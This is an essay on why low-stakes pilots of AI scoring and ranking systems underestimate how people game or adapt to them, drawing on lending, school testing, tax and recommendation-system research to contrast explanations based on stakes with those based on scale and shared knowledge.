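# Why low-stakes pilots underestimate strategic adaptation to AI systems

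## What a pilot measures and how people can respond to a system

Strategic adaptation is any change people make to their behaviour because a system's decision depends on it. Job applicants reword their CVs for screening software, and website owners rearrange their pages for a search engine. An organisation that builds an AI system to score, rank or police people usually runs a pilot, a limited trial before full use, and decides from the results whether to go ahead. But people in a pilot may have little reason or opportunity to adapt, and may begin only once the system matters to them. If so, the system will look better in the pilot than it performs in full use.

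In a study of small-business lending in Kenya, Dlugosch and co-authors gave the same questionnaire on personality and honesty to two groups of business owners (a dissertation chapter, later published as *Personality-based selection of entrepreneurial borrowers to reduce credit risk*, 2018). The researchers told the first group, 421 people who already had loans, that their answers were for research only and would not reach the bank. The second group, 7,607 loan applicants, knew that their score would decide the application. On the integrity scale, existing borrowers averaged 45 and applicants averaged 84. A model built on existing borrowers' answers ranked other existing borrowers by default risk fairly well, with a Gini coefficient of 35.0% (zero is no better than chance, and 100% is a perfect ranking). When the same model ranked applicants, the coefficient was 1.8%.

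These figures call for caution because the existing borrowers came from microfinance lenders, while the applicants came from banks that made larger loans. The difference in answers remained after controlling for gender, revenue and sector, but the test of the models used 342 people from each group, with only a fifth of them held back for checking, so either coefficient could easily be off by ten points. Still, a model built on applicants' own answers reached 20.9% on other applicants. Their answers were still informative, but in a different way, which a lender could learn only from people who wanted a loan. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) reports that digital lenders in Nairobi have since moved to AI models and explored inputs such as mobile-money and airtime logs, but a lender who tests a score on existing customers is in much the same position.

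### Four kinds of adaptation

Some of the applicants' higher scores probably came from lying. But Dlugosch also points out that people with a loan at stake read the questions more attentively, that applying for money makes them think about achievement, and that many sincerely think well of themselves. The existing borrowers may have answered carelessly, so their answers aren't a reliable baseline either. A change in behaviour between pilot and full use can therefore have several causes, only some of which are a problem.

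Gaming is adaptation that improves a person's result from a system without improving what its designers want to measure. The standard example comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, but if a school admitted pupils based on that number, parents could fill an attic with books nobody reads. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, use a narrower definition, under which gaming must win the person an *unwarranted* result. Someone who changes behaviour to escape an unjustified rejection has therefore not gamed the system. Suppose a reliable borrower learns that her irregular phone top-ups wrongly lower her credit score, and starts topping up every Monday. This is gaming under the broad definition but not under the narrower one, because it corrects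 a mistaken score, and it improves the lender's decisions.

Most designers hope people will respond with real improvement, as when a borrower pays down old debts or a pupil reads the books. Whether people do so depends heavily on how easy it is to game the system instead. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a system promotes and demotes people through a series of levels. When gaming takes very little effort, the designer has no way to sustain improvement, and the best available design does without it. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) compares, over an unlimited period, people who never game with people who never improve. In its simulations, never gaming does best among the randomly mixed strategies. Since paying off debts generally takes longer than tidying up a form, a short pilot can miss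 real improvement as well as gaming.

Compliance means doing what a rule requires because a system enforces it, as when drivers slow down for a speed camera. It shades into gaming near the limit of what the rule allows. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated firms under a regulator with a fixed threshold and varied how easily the firms could compute where they stood. With a computable rule instead of an ambiguous one, the measure of conduct bunched near the threshold rose from 0.367 to 0.411, and consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. The firms had become better at staying just within the threshold, which met the letter of the rule but did little to protect consumers. Because this is a simulation, the numbers illustrate a mechanism but don't measure its size in a real market.

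People can also leave. An applicant can borrow elsewhere, a seller can quit the platform, and a user can stop posting. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that people who come to see an arrangement as illegitimate resist it, find ways round it or withdraw. Withdrawal is the easiest of the four responses to overlook because accuracy figures cover only the people who stayed.

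Real behaviour does not always fit these categories neatly. In an online experiment reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), people who knew that an AI would evaluate their work produced more of it than people with a human evaluator, but at lower quality for a given quantity. They also used outside tools more, though this did not seem to explain the difference. An employer would presumably welcome the extra output but not the lower quality, and would draw the wrong conclusion by tracking only one of them.

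### Forms of pilot

Organisations use at least five forms of pilot, which differ in how much reason they give people to adapt. The entries below describe typical cases, and individual trials vary.

| Form | What people in it stand to gain or lose | What they know of the rule | How long they face it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-test: the system scores old records | Nothing; they acted before the system existed | Nothing | Never |
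| Shadow test: the system produces live decisions that nobody acts on | Nothing; the old procedure still decides | Usually nothing, often not even that a test is running | Weeks or months, without consequences |
| Volunteer trial | Little, perhaps a small fee | What the organisers tell them, often that the result will not count | One session to a few weeks |
| Small-share A/B test: a random few per cent of users or traffic meets the new version | Real stakes, but for a seller or publisher only on the traffic in the test | Little; few people know which version they have met | Days or weeks |
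| Regional or lower-league trial | Real stakes, usually smaller than at the top | Often the whole rule, announced in advance | A season or a year |
| Full use | Everything the decision carries | Whatever the operator discloses, plus what people leak or work out | Indefinitely |

Back-tests are inexpensive and can use large datasets. For example, *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2017) examines whether old phone records would have predicted who repaid a loan. It finds two faults in an earlier study that compared the calling habits of credit-card holders who had defaulted with those of holders who had repaid. The calls came after the default, which may itself have changed how people used their phones, and every cardholder had already passed a credit bureau's screening. Both faults concern which people and which period the data cover. Correcting them would not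 show how borrowers will use their phones once they hear that a lender is watching.

Volunteer trials may also miss the people most inclined to distort their answers or withdraw. In the larger, 16-country follow-up to the Kenyan study, between 45% and 80% of the existing borrowers approached agreed to take part, depending on the institution, whereas applicants had to take the test.

Internet companies routinely run A/B tests. Microsoft, Yahoo, Netflix and Amazon run hundreds a year, according to *AgentA/B* (2025), and the practitioners interviewed there complained that user traffic is scarce and that teams compete for it, which is one reason test shares stay small. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but a publisher whose pages appear under the new ranking in only two searches out of a hundred has almost no reason to change anything. How much of the response a small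 pilot share hides can be calculated. *AgentA/B* replaces the users with language-model agents, whose choices on a simulated shopping task pointed in the same direction as those of real customers. Such agents may help with the layout of a page, but they have no loan to win or income to protect unless somebody writes that into the simulation.

Trials in one region or a lower league come closest to full use because the rule applies to a whole community and the results count. However, these trials don't offer the largest rewards.

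### Stakes, scale, time and knowledge

The upper rows of that table differ from the last one in four things: stakes, scale, time and knowledge of the rule. Stakes are what a person gains or loses by the decision. The higher they are, the more effort and money it is worth spending to adapt. Scale is how many people and decisions the system covers. If a system makes a million decisions, a trick that works once works many times, and more people can discover it and pass it on. Time is strictly part of scale, but it also has a separate effect, because people need it to experiment and to make changes that are slow to bring benefits. People can learn the rule from the operator, if it discloses how their behaviour turns into a decision. They can also learn it from leaks or by watching who gets accepted, which is why Hardt and colleagues do not regard secrecy as a robust defence.

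People can sometimes adapt to a system without inside knowledge of it. Dlugosch expected the largest shifts on traits that any layperson would connect with repaying a loan, and the results roughly support this. Whether a loan was at stake accounted for about 15% of the variation in integrity scores and 9% in conscientiousness, but 1% in openness to experience. Applicants could guess that a bank prefers honest customers without seeing the scoring formula. Guessing how airtime logs affect a score is much harder, so inside knowledge probably matters more there.

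In a staged rollout, where an operator introduces a system in steps, all four factors tend to rise together. A lender who moves from a few hundred test customers to the whole country makes larger loans to more people over more months, and by then many applicants have shared what they learned. If defaults climb in the second year, any of the four could be responsible, but the remedies differ. A small pilot with real loans would have revealed the problem if stakes were the cause, but not if it took a crowd of borrowers to find the weak spot. Even the Kenyan comparison does not completely isolate stakes, because the two groups dealt with different kinds of bank.

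A pilot's organisers therefore want to know the gap between how people behave under the system in full use and how they behave under the same system in the pilot. Trivedi and colleagues give a formal version, the "train-test-deploy gap", which they define as the systematic divergence between a system's performance on historical data and its performance on data that people produce in response to it. Their definition also covers responses by institutions and other algorithms. It does not specify how large the gap is in any given case or which of the four conditions causes it.

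### Goodhart, Lucas and performative prediction

Economists described this gap in the 1970s, decades before machine-learning researchers treated it formally. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience that followed troublesome. Central banks in several countries were choosing money-supply targets in those years, and each picked the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by authorities trying to use it to steer the economy. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line, based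 on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Later evidence supported it. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites work across developed economies in which the targeted measure behaved differently from the others in each country. The encyclopedia entry adds a point missing from popular versions of the law, that the authorities who set a target have an interest in seeing it met and may ignore manipulation by others. The same could be true of a team that needs its pilot to succeed.

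Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) supplied the analysis that Goodhart's remark lacked. Governments in the 1970s compared policies using economic forecasting models that contained fixed numbers for people's behaviour, such as how much they spend out of an extra pound of income. Lucas objected that those numbers reflect people's best choices under the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the numbers. A model can therefore forecast well for years under one policy and still be useless for judging another. In his example of a tax credit for investment, a firm that expects the credit to vanish next year hurries to buy machines now. The effect on the capital it wants to hold is (2 + *r* − *d*)/(*r* + *d*) times that of a permanent credit, where *r* is the cost of capital and *d* the rate at which machines wear out. With Lucas's figures of 14% and 15%, the ratio is about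 seven. For a credit that lasts a year on average and returns after about five, it is still about 4.5. So a trial with a known end date can also provoke more adaptation than the permanent policy would, at least where people can change when they act. Lucas adds that people's responses to a rule become predictable only if they understand the rule. If they have to infer it from a series of unexplained decisions, their responses will be too unsystematic to forecast.

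*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to machine learning. It starts from a bank that considers an applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In standard machine learning the data come from a fixed distribution, but here they come from D(θ), which depends on the model's settings θ. The right measure of a model is therefore its average error on the data it brings about. Suppose, for example, that a feature *X* is +1 or −1, the model gives an outcome the probability ½ + θ*X*, and the true probability is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*, where ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Training on data from before the launch gives θ = μ. Repeated retraining on fresh data leads to μ/(1 − ε), while the setting with the least error is μ/(1 − 2ε). For μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, these three values are 0.20, 0.27 and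 0.40, so the pre-launch setting is half the best one, and retraining closes only a third of the gap. If people react too sharply to small changes in the model, retraining may never settle.

The framework covers gaming as a special case, along with self-defeating predictions, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto another road. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map D(·) is fixed, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. But the Kenyan lenders gave the same questionnaire to two groups and got very different answers. D can describe a pilot only if it depends on the stakes, the scale, the time and what people know, as well as on the model.

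## The view that gaming waits for high stakes

Gaming takes money, effort or risk, together called the manipulation cost. A borrower who wants to look more reliable than she is has to find out what the lender's system rewards, change her habits or her answers, and perhaps risk being caught. If approval is worth little to her, she has little reason to do any of this. So a lender who offers trial users a few dollars and sees honest behaviour has learned very little about how people will behave when a loan could keep their shop open.

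The case is strong because it needs few assumptions. It holds as long as gaming isn't worth the trouble for what the pilot offers but is worth it for what the finished system offers. The rule doesn't have to leak, no crowd has to search for weak spots, and people don't have to become less honest between the pilot and full use.

### When gaming pays

Strategic classification, the field named after the 2015 paper by Hardt and colleagues, starts from this comparison of gain and cost. In their game, a "Jury", such as a school, publishes a rule *f* that gives each applicant +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. A "Contestant" sees the rule and may change her features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), for a payoff of *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Moving from rejection to acceptance gains her 2, so she changes her features only if she can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. An applicant whom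 the rule already accepts changes nothing. The Jury wants its verdicts to match what applicants were like before they changed anything, so it must anticipate their response when choosing the rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses this formulation and proves that finding even a locally best rule is computationally hard in general.

The gain of 2 is a convention that hides how much acceptance is worth. If acceptance is worth ten times as much, applicants will spend up to ten times as much to get it. Suppose a school accepts children from homes with at least 100 books, and second-hand books cost $1 each. When a place is worth $1,000 to the parents, even a family with no books will buy a hundred. If the school first tests the rule with a $20 voucher as the prize, only families that already own more than 80 books will bother. The trial would reveal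 some gaming, but only among families just below the cut-off, who hardly differ from those above it, so the organisers could reasonably conclude that gaming does little harm.

Hardt and colleagues assume that applicants know the rule, but in practice finding out what a system rewards can cost more than acting on it. Suppose a lender's score has a weak spot that raises a borrower's chance of approval by 30 percentage points if she exploits it. Discovering the weak spot costs her $20 in time and failed attempts, and using it costs another $2. If approval is worth *V* dollars to her, gaming the score brings in 0.30 × *V* on average, so it is worthwhile only if *V* is more than about $73. In a pilot where approval is worth $5, the expected gain is $1.50, so even a participant clever enough to spot the weakness immediately would lose money by spending $2 to use it. If approval is worth $200, the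 expected gain is $60, which leaves the borrower $38 ahead after both costs.

But the value of a $200 loan depends on whether the borrower plans to repay it. A shopkeeper who means to repay might make $40 from the stock she buys with the loan, and gaming would bring her $12 and cost her $22. For someone who plans to disappear with the money, approval is worth the full $200. So as loans get larger, the first people tempted to game may be those the lender most wants to keep out, and the losses could be worse than the number of gamers suggests.

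### Gradual and all-or-nothing responses

The $73 threshold arises because the cost is fixed. The borrower either pays $22 for the whole benefit or pays nothing. But many kinds of gaming come in degrees, and Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, give these a cost that grows with the square of the change. A person whose natural behaviour is *x*₀ and who moves to *x* pays ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)², where *c* measures how costly the behaviour is for her to manipulate. If the system rewards her with β for each unit of *x*, she carries on until the next small step costs as much as it brings in. That happens at

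*x* = *x*₀ + β/*c*.

Observed behaviour equals natural behaviour plus the ratio of the reward per unit to the manipulation cost. The first small step takes almost no effort, so even a tiny reward produces a tiny response.

Suppose each extra phone top-up in a month adds two percentage points to a borrower's chance of approval, and *c* is $1. When approval is worth $5, an extra top-up adds 10 cents in expected value, and she makes one every ten months. When approval is worth $200, she makes four a month. The table compares her with two groups of borrowers who could exploit the 30-point weak spot. Doing so costs everyone in the first group $22, while costs in the second are spread evenly between $2 and $42. All the figures are invented.

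| What approval is worth | Gradual response: extra top-ups a month | Same fixed cost for everyone: share who game | Varied fixed costs: share who game |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| $20 | 0.4 | 0% | 10% |
| $100 | 2 | 100% | 70% |
| $200 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

If people respond gradually, a low-stakes pilot contains usable information, because its organisers could measure the response at $5 and multiply by forty. But such a small response is hard to detect. If top-ups normally vary with a standard deviation of three a month, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 14,000 people in each of two groups, while detecting a difference of four takes about ten per group. With fixed costs, no sample is large enough, because nobody responds at $5. Doubling the pilot's reward to $10 would produce a slight response in the last column and none in the one before it, so two low-stakes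 trials in a row could both show no gaming.

Which model fits better depends on the behaviour. People can vary how many extra text messages they send, but buying a forged payslip is an all-or-nothing choice. Björkegren and colleagues call the squared cost a reasonable if imperfect approximation for the phone users they studied in Kenya. The two models can be hard to tell apart from aggregate figures, because a group can respond by degrees even when each member makes an all-or-nothing choice, as the borrowers in the last column do.

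Low stakes can also lead a designer to choose the wrong rule. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, the behaviour that best predicts the outcome is also the easiest to change, and people who naturally score well on it can change their behaviour at a tenth of the cost that others bear. An ordinary regression has a squared error of 0.27 on behaviour from before the rule applies, and 3,961 once people respond to it. A rule that accounts for gaming from the start has an error of 9.16 beforehand and 1.94 afterwards. A designer who compared the two rules on behaviour without incentives would pick the regression. Even after a thousand rounds of retraining on fresh data, the regression's error is still above 500. The errors are this large because of the costs chosen for the simulation, but the ranking can reverse with less extreme costs.

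Björkegren and colleagues warn that firms which learn about gaming from their own mistakes may suffer little when stakes are low but great harm when they are high. Their argument is about retraining, not pilots, but it applies equally to a lender who treats a trial with little sign of gaming as proof that the score is safe.

### Why differences between people matter

More gaming doesn't always mean worse decisions. If every applicant adds exactly ten points to her score, the ranking stays the same, and the lender can restore its old decisions by raising the cut-off ten points. The same holds for the gradual model if *c* is the same for everyone. As Björkegren and colleagues note, only the constant in the rule then needs adjusting, though people may still put a lot of effort into gaming. An honest applicant who refuses to game her score also loses out, and a lender looking only at overall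 accuracy might not notice. On the Kenyan loan questionnaire, the ranking of applicants changed, so a uniform shift alone can't explain the higher integrity scores.

The greater damage comes when some people can game more easily than others. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, describe each person by two characteristics. Her natural action, η, is what she would do if nobody drew conclusions from it. Her gaming ability, γ, determines how cheaply she can go beyond that. An observer, such as a lender, sees only her actual action *x* and tries to infer η. In the leading example, which Frankel and Kartik (2020) set out in slides for a later paper, she chooses *x* to maximise

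*s* · η̂(*x*) − (*x* − η)²/γ,

where *s* is the stakes and η̂(*x*) is the observer's estimate of η after seeing *x*. At low stakes people stay close to their natural actions, and *x* reveals η fairly well. As the stakes rise, people with high γ pull away from the rest. A high *x* may now come from a high η, a high γ or some of each, and the observer can't tell which. Frankel and Kartik prove that higher stakes make the action reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

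The linear version of the model makes it possible to work out how fast this happens. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), a person's action is

*x* = η + *m*βγ,

where β is the weight that the decision-maker puts on *x*, and *m* can stand for the stakes. This is Björkegren and colleagues' equation with *m*γ in place of 1/*c*. Suppose η and γ vary equally and independently across people, and β is 1. The share of the variation in *x* that comes from η is then 1/(1 + *m*²). With *m* at 0.1 that share is 99%, with *m* at 1 it is 50%, and with *m* at 2 it is 20%. So a trial at a tenth of the full stakes would produce a tenth of the change in behaviour, but only about a fiftieth of the loss of information. Even where people respond gradually, then, a low-stakes pilot makes the harm look smaller than a simple scaling-up would suggest.

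The best rule also changes with the stakes. For *m* = 1, Frankel and Kartik calculate that the best weight is about 0.59. Their "naive" designer, who relies on data from before the rule applied, uses a weight of 1 and in this example does no better than someone who gives everybody the same average decision. A designer who keeps re-estimating the rule on new data settles at 0.68, which is closer but still too high. For *m* = 0.1, the best weight is 0.98, so a trial at a tenth of the stakes would seem to confirm the naive designer's choice of 1.

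Frankel and Kartik also point out that stakes can rise without any change by the original decision-maker. Showing people's actions to additional observers can worsen the information that existing observers get. If a second lender adopts the first lender's score, a good score becomes worth more, so more people have reason to game it. The first lender's decisions may then suffer even though its loans are the same size as before, and its own pilot would not have revealed the problem.

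### When higher stakes improve the information

Frankel and Kartik's result depends on several assumptions. People must differ in gaming ability, since otherwise *x* reveals η at any level of stakes. They must also understand how the observer will interpret their actions. In the lending and search examples, effort spent on gaming produces nothing of value to the decision-maker. The decision-maker must also care mainly about η, and Frankel and Kartik point out that the advice to put less weight on the data can reverse if the decision-maker cares enough about γ. They also describe a class of models, going back to the economist Michael Spence, in which people with more of the desired trait find the rewarded action easier. In these models the action can sort people perfectly, even though everyone does more of it than they naturally would.

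Gaming ability can have value to the decision-maker, as it did in Brazil. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied the ENEM, a national exam that many pupils took in their last year of school because the government used it to measure school quality. From 2009, Brazil's highly selective federal universities began to replace their own entrance tests with the ENEM, some at once and others five or more years later. Since most Brazilian students attend university near home, similar pupils took the same exam with little at stake in one state and a university place at stake in another.

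When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public school pupils widened by about 10% because private school pupils scored higher. The gains were especially large at private schools with a curriculum built around test preparation. This is what one would expect if pupils respond to stakes and some are better equipped to do so. But the scores also became better predictors of whether students stayed at university and graduated, with correlations rising by roughly 10–30%, depending on the measure. Prediction also improved among students on the same degree programmes, so the improvement wasn't simply due to high scorers getting into better universities. Pupils had improved across a wide range of skills, and the skills that improved most tended to be those that best predicted success at university.

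A low-stakes trial of the ENEM would thus have underestimated both how much people adapt and how well the exam works. The Brazilian evidence supports the claim that higher stakes change behaviour, but contradicts the claim that this must make a system's verdicts worse. Many of these pupils seem to have done the equivalent of reading the books in the books example. The higher stakes made the exam more accurate, but also left poorer pupils further behind.

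### Chicago's school tests

Higher stakes had a less welcome effect in Chicago. In 1996–97 the city's public schools introduced an accountability policy based on pupils' test results. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, the district put 71 elementary schools on academic probation that year, and teachers and administrators in those schools reported being extremely worried about their jobs. Staff at other schools strongly wanted to avoid probation.

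Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, followed individual pupils through the district's records. Scores might have been rising even without the policy, and Education Next mentions that immigration or the return of middle-class families could have changed who was taking the tests. Jacob therefore compared the results with Chicago's earlier trend and with changes in other large Midwestern cities. Achievement in maths and reading rose sharply relative to both after the policy began.

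A second, state-run exam with low stakes offers a more revealing comparison. If the children had become better at maths and reading in general, their scores on this exam should have risen too, but the policy did not raise them for younger pupils. Jacob then examined the answers to individual questions and concluded that the gains on the high-stakes test came from skills specific to that test and greater effort by pupils. Teachers also adapted by placing more pupils in special education, making more of them repeat a year pre-emptively, and shifting attention away from science and social studies, where less depended on the results.

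Jacob studies school accountability, but the years before the policy were much like a very large pilot. Pupils across the city were already taking the tests, and teachers had had years to become familiar with them. The main change in 1996–97 was to the consequences of a bad result. That makes Chicago better evidence for the importance of stakes than a typical product launch, where the number of users grows along with the stakes. It also suggests that a long and very broad trial can miss a good deal of adaptation if the results don't matter enough to the people involved.

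The difference between the two exams is an imprecise measure of gaming, however. A child who tries harder on a test that counts will score higher without having learned more, but she hasn't gamed it in any troubling sense. Her score on the other exam may be low only because she saw no reason to concentrate. Some of the difference could therefore reflect poor measurement at low stakes, just as existing borrowers in Kenya may have answered carelessly. The shift away from science is harder to explain this way, and is what one would expect if teachers had worked out which subjects could put their school on probation.

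Teachers adapted to the test as well as pupils. Much of the pressure fell on teachers, who could decide what a class studied and which pupils went into special education. For an AI system, a similar role might fall to loan brokers or search consultants, whose income depends on many decisions at once. A pilot that offers each applicant $5 may not matter to the applicants or to a broker, while the full system is worth thousands of dollars to the broker and a modest sum to each client.

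### What higher stakes alone should do

If stakes are decisive, raising the reward alone should increase gaming. If the invented lender offered the same hundred people approval worth $200 instead of $5, over the same month and with the same information, some of them should start spending the $20 to look for the weak spot. If gaming depends mainly on scale, a hundred people should find little in a month, however much approval is worth.

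The opposite experiment would be just as informative. The lender could keep approval at $5, extend the offer to a million people for a year, and explain the weak spot to all of them. Exploiting it would still cost $2 for an expected gain of $1.50, so if gaming depends on the stakes, hardly anyone should do it. A sharp rise in gaming would be strong evidence against the view.

Who adapts first should also depend on which explanation is right. If stakes matter most, the applicants with the most to gain will adapt first, and behaviour that is easy to change will lose its value as a signal before behaviour that is hard to change. If gaming spreads mainly by word of mouth, the first to adapt will be the people who hear about the trick early, including many with little at stake. Cutting the reward again is a less clear test. At $50, a newcomer has no reason to spend $22 for an expected gain of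 $15, but someone who already knows the weak spot pays only $2 and will carry on.

The same arithmetic shows that stakes alone can't fully explain gaming. Below about $7, gaming isn't worthwhile even for borrowers who already know how to do it, and above $73 it is worthwhile even for those who must discover the method themselves. Between those amounts, it is worthwhile only for borrowers who learn the method from someone who has already discovered it.

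## The view that scale, time and shared knowledge matter more

A lender could run its pilot with real loans and still see no gaming. Suppose approval is worth $50 to a borrower, both in the pilot and after launch. The hypothetical weak spot from earlier costs $20 to find and $2 to use, and it raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points. A borrower acting alone would spend $22 for an expected gain of $15, so she has no reason to look for it. If 20 borrowers split the cost of finding it, each pays only $3 in total, and gaming is worthwhile once approval is worth more than $10. All 20 then have a reason to game the score, even though the loans are no larger than in the pilot.

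When *n* people share a trick, gaming pays for each of them if approval is worth more than (20/*n* + 2)/0.30 dollars. The threshold is $73 for one person and $40 for two, so if approval is worth $50, gaming pays for two friends who compare notes. One borrower can also spread the $20 cost if she takes out a small loan every few weeks and uses the trick each time. She can't do this in a pilot where everybody applies only once.

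Participants in a small, randomly selected pilot are also unlikely to know each other. Suppose each borrower talks about loans with 20 others. If the lender picks 1% of applicants at random, the chance that at least one of a participant's 20 contacts is also in the pilot is about 18%. If it tests the score on everyone in one town, all 20 are probably in it. The two pilots could have the same number of participants and the same loans. Random selection is usually the better way to run an experiment, but here it leaves out most of the people with whom a participant would share a trick.

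In practice, borrowers rarely split a bill like this. Somebody has to spend the $20 first, and at $50 nobody gains by doing so alone. The trick therefore has to spread some other way. Someone to whom approval is worth far more may find it and tell others, someone may discover it by accident, an adviser may sell it, or the operator may reveal it.

### Accident, imitation and trial

Accidental discovery depends almost entirely on how many people encounter the system. If a borrower has a one in 10,000 chance of stumbling on the weak spot in any month, a one-month pilot with 500 people has about a 5% chance of producing a single discovery. A million borrowers would make about 100 discoveries in the first month after launch. If one person finds the weak spot and the number who know about it doubles every month, eight people will know after three months and about 4,000 after a year, so a three-month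 trial could end just before the problem became visible.

People can also copy successful applicants without understanding why they succeeded. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) adds this behaviour to the theory of strategic classification. In its model, a person responds both to the rule and to earlier decisions, by making her features similar to those of somebody the system has already accepted. Her options therefore depend on who has been accepted and what their features are. The paper proves that the standard model can't represent this behaviour, but it is theoretical and doesn't measure how often people copy. Still, an applicant in a pilot that has approved only 30 people may not know any of them, and so may have nobody to copy.

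Other people learn by watching what the system does to them. Some Uber drivers have learned that the company's algorithm doesn't penalise frequent cancellations, so they cancel low-paying rides they would otherwise accept. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) uses this example to introduce a model in which users choose their behaviour based partly on what the platform will infer from it. A Facebook user, for instance, might avoid clicking on a post she likes because she doesn't want a feed full of similar ones. Lucas's objection applies in this model too, because data collected under one algorithm don't reliably predict the same user's behaviour under another. Strategic behaviour can raise the platform's payoff at first, provided the algorithm stays fixed and the user's interests are close enough to the platform's. Early results could therefore look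 good partly because users are adapting. In the model, though, users fully know the algorithm from the start, so it doesn't show how long they would take to learn it.

### Advisers and local knowledge

Some weak spots are too expensive for any applicant to look for alone. Suppose the lender closes the $20 gap and the next one costs $50,000 in test applications to find. No borrower would search for it on her own unless approval were worth more than $166,000 to her, but an adviser with enough clients might. When approval is worth $200, the trick is worth at most $58 to a client after the $2 it costs to use, so an adviser could earn no more than $29,000 from 500 pilot participants, which is less than the search costs. Among a million applicants, the adviser could charge $10 and break even with 5,000 clients, or one applicant in 200. Raising the pilot's stakes to their full level would not reveal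 this kind of gaming, because the pilot would still have too few participants.

The best evidence that knowledge matters when stakes are equal comes from the American tax system. The Earned Income Tax Credit pays low earners a refund that rises with their earnings, levels off and then falls. Employers report wages to the tax authority, but self-employed people report their own income, so they can choose the figure that brings the largest refund. Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods*, examined tax records from 1996 to 2009. In Chicago, 7.4% of claimants were self-employed and reported exactly the income that maximised their refund, compared with 0.6% in Rapid City, South Dakota, although the same federal schedule applied in both places. Nationally, the practice almost tripled over the period, and most of it was misreporting, according to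 audits.

The records of people who moved suggest that learning, rather than some other difference between cities, explains the pattern. People who moved to areas where the practice was common began to report incomes closer to the best figure, and those who moved away from such areas continued to do so. If local honesty or enforcement were responsible, the second group should have stopped. The practice was also more common where many people claimed the credit, where professional tax preparers were available and where people searched Google for tax terms more often. This fits the idea that advisers spread the practice, although preparers may open offices where they expect customers.

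One finding fits poorly with the view that stakes determine how much people adapt. A first child makes a household eligible for a much larger refund, so people gain much more by reporting the income that maximizes it. But in areas where few people knew the schedule, self-employed people's reported incomes hardly changed when they had a first child. Most of them probably knew that the credit existed. Chetty and colleagues cite interviews with 42 families in which 90% had heard of the credit, but only two families knew that they needed to earn a certain amount to get the most from it. If the government had first piloted the credit in Rapid City, it would have seen little misreporting, even with full refunds for everyone in town.

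### Producers and the small pilot share

Publishers, sellers and video makers usually produce one version of their work for everyone. Suppose a publisher could spend $1,000 rewriting its pages to suit a new ranking system, and the extra visitors would bring in $20,000 a year. In a four-week test on 2% of searches, the same rewrite would earn about $31, so the publisher does nothing, even if it knows exactly how the new system works. For a producer, a small pilot share is nearly equivalent to low stakes, so the explanations based on scale and on stakes both predict that the pilot will miss the response.

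Employers in Denmark behaved much like this publisher. The Danish tax rate on additional earnings rises sharply at a certain income, which gives employees a reason to keep their earnings just below it. About 60% of wage earners have no deductions, so they all reach that point at the same wage. In *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2009) found that wages clustered there, even among employees whose large deductions meant that their tax rate didn't change at that wage. Employers had evidently designed jobs for the majority. About 3% of workers paid the maximum tax-deductible pension contribution and reached the higher rate at a wage 33,000 kroner higher. Wages clustered at that point too, but not among workers with small deductions, which suggests that the 3% had found suitable jobs by themselves and that employers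 hadn't designed jobs for them. Many A/B tests include a similar share of users, although jobs differ from web pages. The Danish records also support the view that stakes matter, since the response, relative to the incentive, was three to five times as strong at the largest tax changes as at smaller ones.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, provide a formula for what a small test gets wrong. A platform runs an old system π₀ and tries a new one, π₁, on a pilot share ρ of its users. Write *Y*(π, *D*) for the average result of system π, such as revenue or the number of returning users, when it faces a mix *D* of users, items and circumstances. During the test both systems face the same mix, *D*(ρ), so the measured effect is

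τ(ρ) = *Y*(π₁, *D*(ρ)) − *Y*(π₀, *D*(ρ)).

If the platform gave one system to everyone, users and producers would eventually settle into a different mix, *D*(π₁) or *D*(π₀). The effect of a full launch is therefore

τ\* = *Y*(π₁, *D*(π₁)) − *Y*(π₀, *D*(π₀)).

The algorithm adaptation bias is the difference, τ(ρ) − τ\*, which can also be written as

[*Y*(π₁, *D*(ρ)) − *Y*(π₁, *D*(π₁))] − [*Y*(π₀, *D*(ρ)) − *Y*(π₀, *D*(π₀))].

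The left-hand bracket compares the new system's results during the test with its results once everyone has adapted to it. The right-hand bracket does the same for the old system. When ρ is small, the old system still governs nearly everything, so the right-hand bracket is close to zero and the bias comes almost entirely from the new system.

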